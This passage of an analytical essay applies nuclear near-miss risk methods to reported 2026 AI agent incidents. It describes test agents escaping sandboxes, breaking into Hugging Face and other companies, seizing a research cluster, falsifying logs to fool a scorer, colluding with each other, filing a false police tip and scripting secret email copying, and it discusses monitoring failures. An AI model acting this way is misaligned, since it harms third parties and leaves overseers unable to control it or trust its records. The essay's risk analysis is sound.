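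That sounds reassuring until one asks how many runs there are in a year. A million runs a year at that rate would allow twenty-one catastrophes. More generally, if there have been n uses in T years without a catastrophe, the upper bound per use is about 3/n and there are n/T uses a year. Multiplying the two gives

3/n × n/T = 3/T.

The number of uses cancels out, so with T = 4 the bound is still 0.75 catastrophes a year, which corresponds to a 53 per cent chance of at least one in a year.

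Growth in use raises the upper bound. If the number of uses doubles every year, the fifth year has sixteen times as many uses as the first, compared with fifteen times as many in the four years on record combined. The upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in the fifth year is then 96 per cent.

A clean record among weak AI systems is also little evidence about the risk from more capable ones. Suppose the annual risk was 0.1 per cent in the first year and tripled every year after that. The chance of four clean years would be 96 per cent, the same as at a constant risk of 1 per cent. But the risk in the fifth year would be 8.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and nobody could tell from the record which case was true. The risk could also fall as developers improve their safeguards, and nobody could tell that from a clean record either.

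Uses of AI vary more than flights do, and summarising a letter hardly tests whether an agent would attack a company. The uses may not be independent either, since agents can influence each other, as they did in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep most agents apart from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

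METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check methods, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

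Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access on 13 July. Many agents had stopped a day earlier, for reasons METR does not know. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, and over the next six days agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests after an alert on 19 July and connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI's technical report says that by 23 July it had stopped its work with that family of models and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

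For this to become a catastrophe, the agents would have needed an aim beyond passing a test, a way to keep running where nobody could find them or shut them down, and the means to kill or rule on a huge scale. The reports show hints of the first two but no sign of the third. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

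Other agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the probability of escalation is unknown even for the best-documented AI incident.

### Anthropic's three breaches

News of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm providing the test environment, the internet was available, and Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. NORAD had the opposite problem in November 1979, when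 a simulated attack appeared on live warning screens.

The three incidents ended differently. In four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, and Anthropic does not describe anything interrupting it. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on fifteen real systems before the public registry's security removed it about an hour after publication. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

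Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape, so a catastrophe would have required a different motive as well as far more access. In that respect, these breaches were further from catastrophe than the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic did not discover the breaches until 24 July, and the two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed them.

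### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI counted nineteen such actions. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some.

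The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, to the best of the institute's knowledge, did no real harm. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would still have had to succeed in their attacks, continue undetected and acquire a far larger aim.

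Even so, AISI had not expected anything so severe. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance". That request is reasonable, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and the public cannot buy the models in the form it tested.

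The table compares how long each organisation took to discover what its agents were doing:

| Incident | Began | Organisation discovered it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Anthropic's breaches | April | 24 July | One model stopped itself; a registry removed the package; no known intervention in the others |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI contained it |

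Only AISI stopped its own agents while the incident was still going on.

The two published rates also differ widely. Anthropic found unauthorised access in one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in twelve. This is partly because Anthropic looked through many kinds of test, while AISI used a challenge with internet access. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, and by that standard AISI's total would apparently be zero, since all the attempts there failed. Neither rate can serve as a general frequency of AI near misses.

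### Fragile system or contained failures

The strongest support for seeing the July attack as a warning comes from OpenAI's own account, which calls it a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. The on-call staff traced it to a test and said there was no need to stop the run, which continued until the affected system failed on 4 July.

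Petrov, like OpenAI, decided that a warning did not call for action. He was right because his warning was false, whereas OpenAI's was true. The nuclear incidents show the value of officers who doubt warnings, but the same attitude can be dangerous in an AI company.

OpenAI then tried to fix the problem by removing exposed credentials and blocking some routes, and it restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. This is a good reason to be sceptical when a company says it has fixed the cause of an incident.

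The argument that these failures were contained rests on what happened afterwards. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in tests and training that involve tools. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, also records a temporary halt in training. Anthropic writes that only the newest of its three models stopped by itself, which, with the other facts, gives it "cautious optimism", but it warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

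OpenAI makes a similar argument about its products. It reran the tests with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims come from OpenAI, which designed these checks after it knew what to look for. METR did not assess whether the safeguards work.

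Even if the hundredfold figure is right, it applies to each run. If customers ran agents a thousand times as often as testers do, there would be ten times as many incidents among customers as in tests, despite the safeguards.

On balance, the July evidence fits the fragile reading better. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems, and OpenAI discovered its own role a week later. The damage probably stayed small mainly because the agents, even with administrator control of a research cluster, were still trying to pass a test. Such limited aims would count as a safeguard if developers could reliably train agents to have them, but OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

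The argument about repairs is harder to judge so soon. But an AI company loses little by acting on a false alarm, which does favour the optimists. An engineer who acts on a false warning about agents interrupts a test, while a president who did the same with a warning of missiles would start a nuclear war. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false, a rule that no nuclear power could safely adopt for launching missiles.

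### Later incidents and what companies disclose

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed three more cases, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). Its agents had sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. A week later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company rated two of the incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

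On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The Hindustan Times says the agent never ran them and OpenAI was unsure what had caused the behaviour. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian on andreyex.ru, reports that about forty agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, on 20 October. The agents were part of an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs, which had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

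Based on the published details, all of these incidents were further from a catastrophe than the Hugging Face attack was. They also don't show whether the summer's repairs worked, because some of them may have happened before the repairs and become known only later.

Incidents are often disclosed late. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's list of fifty-nine publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was seventy days. That is much shorter than the almost forty years it took for the story of B-59's torpedo to emerge, but a count made in December will still miss many incidents from the autumn.

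Companies also decide much of what the public learns. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements in drafting.

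A company might also have reasons to exaggerate. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the first disclosures were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

Missing information about the causes of incidents matters more than missing incidents. Manifold found that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. As with nuclear near misses, a longer list of survived incidents barely changes the estimated risk. After four years without a catastrophe, the estimate is 24 per cent a year with fifty-nine survived incidents and would be 25 per cent with ten times as many. Knowing why an agent stopped, and what it would have done if it hadn't, could change the estimate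 far more.

### Which parts of the method carry over

Baum and colleagues' list of nuclear incidents happens to include fifty-nine after the Second World War, the same number as Manifold's list of AI incidents, so an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the average chance of escalation applies to both. Because the nuclear incidents are spread over seventy-two years, this limit implies a risk of at most about 4 per cent a year. Manifold's incidents fall within fifteen months, so the same limit would allow more than two AI catastrophes a year. Counting near misses works equally well in both fields, but the AI list covers too short a period to put a useful upper limit on the annual risk.

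Accident chains are harder to apply to AI. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler could build a fault tree because NORAD's warnings moved through known conferences to one person who could order a launch. People don't agree on what sequence of events would lead to an AI catastrophe. Someone who expects it to begin with agents breaking into computer networks will think the July attack covered a good part of the sequence. Someone who expects people to hand over decisions gradually and monitor the systems less and less may consider the attack hardly relevant. Russell suggests that loss of control could also occur in financial markets. When people disagree this much about the steps, multiplying their guesses would probably produce a spread as wide as in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops.

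It is also unclear how much can be learned from tests about ordinary use. In all three summer cases, the testers had removed safeguards that customers would normally have. An incident in such a test is good evidence mainly about similar tests, just as a false alarm in a calm period is weak evidence about crises. To apply it to public products, an analyst needs to know how much the safeguards help and how much more often people use the products than testers run such tests.

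The constant-rate model fits AI worst of all because AI systems are replaced so quickly. The United States and Russia have kept some kinds of missile for decades, so a fault from 1980 can still be evidence about the present risk. OpenAI locked away the model behind the Hugging Face attack ten days after the attack ended. If each new generation of models counted as a new system, six months without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of more than 99 per cent on the annual probability of one. Pooling the generations gives a longer record only if the old models resemble the new ones in the ways that affect the risk. Observation selection makes little practical difference because the AI record contains so little information even without it.

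AI researchers have better evidence than historians of the Cold War in one respect, because they can repeat their tests and nobody can replay October 1962 with a different officer on the submarine B-59. AISI ran its challenge 122 times, and OpenAI built a test to measure how often its models attack infrastructure with and without particular safeguards. Researchers can measure some of the early steps in a chain of events that could lead to catastrophe, whereas Hellman had to rely on what Kennedy and Bundy remembered. They can also compare safeguards, which was also the most reliable use of Barrett and colleagues' model.

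Repeated tests have limits. Claude's mistakes about what was real show that a model's behaviour in a simulation may depend on whether it believes it is in one. Investigators could not question the main model from the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Nobody can safely test the last steps of a catastrophe, in which agents would permanently escape human control.

METR has proposed independent investigations that would go further than the one it carried out in August. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, by which time the developer may already be training its next model.
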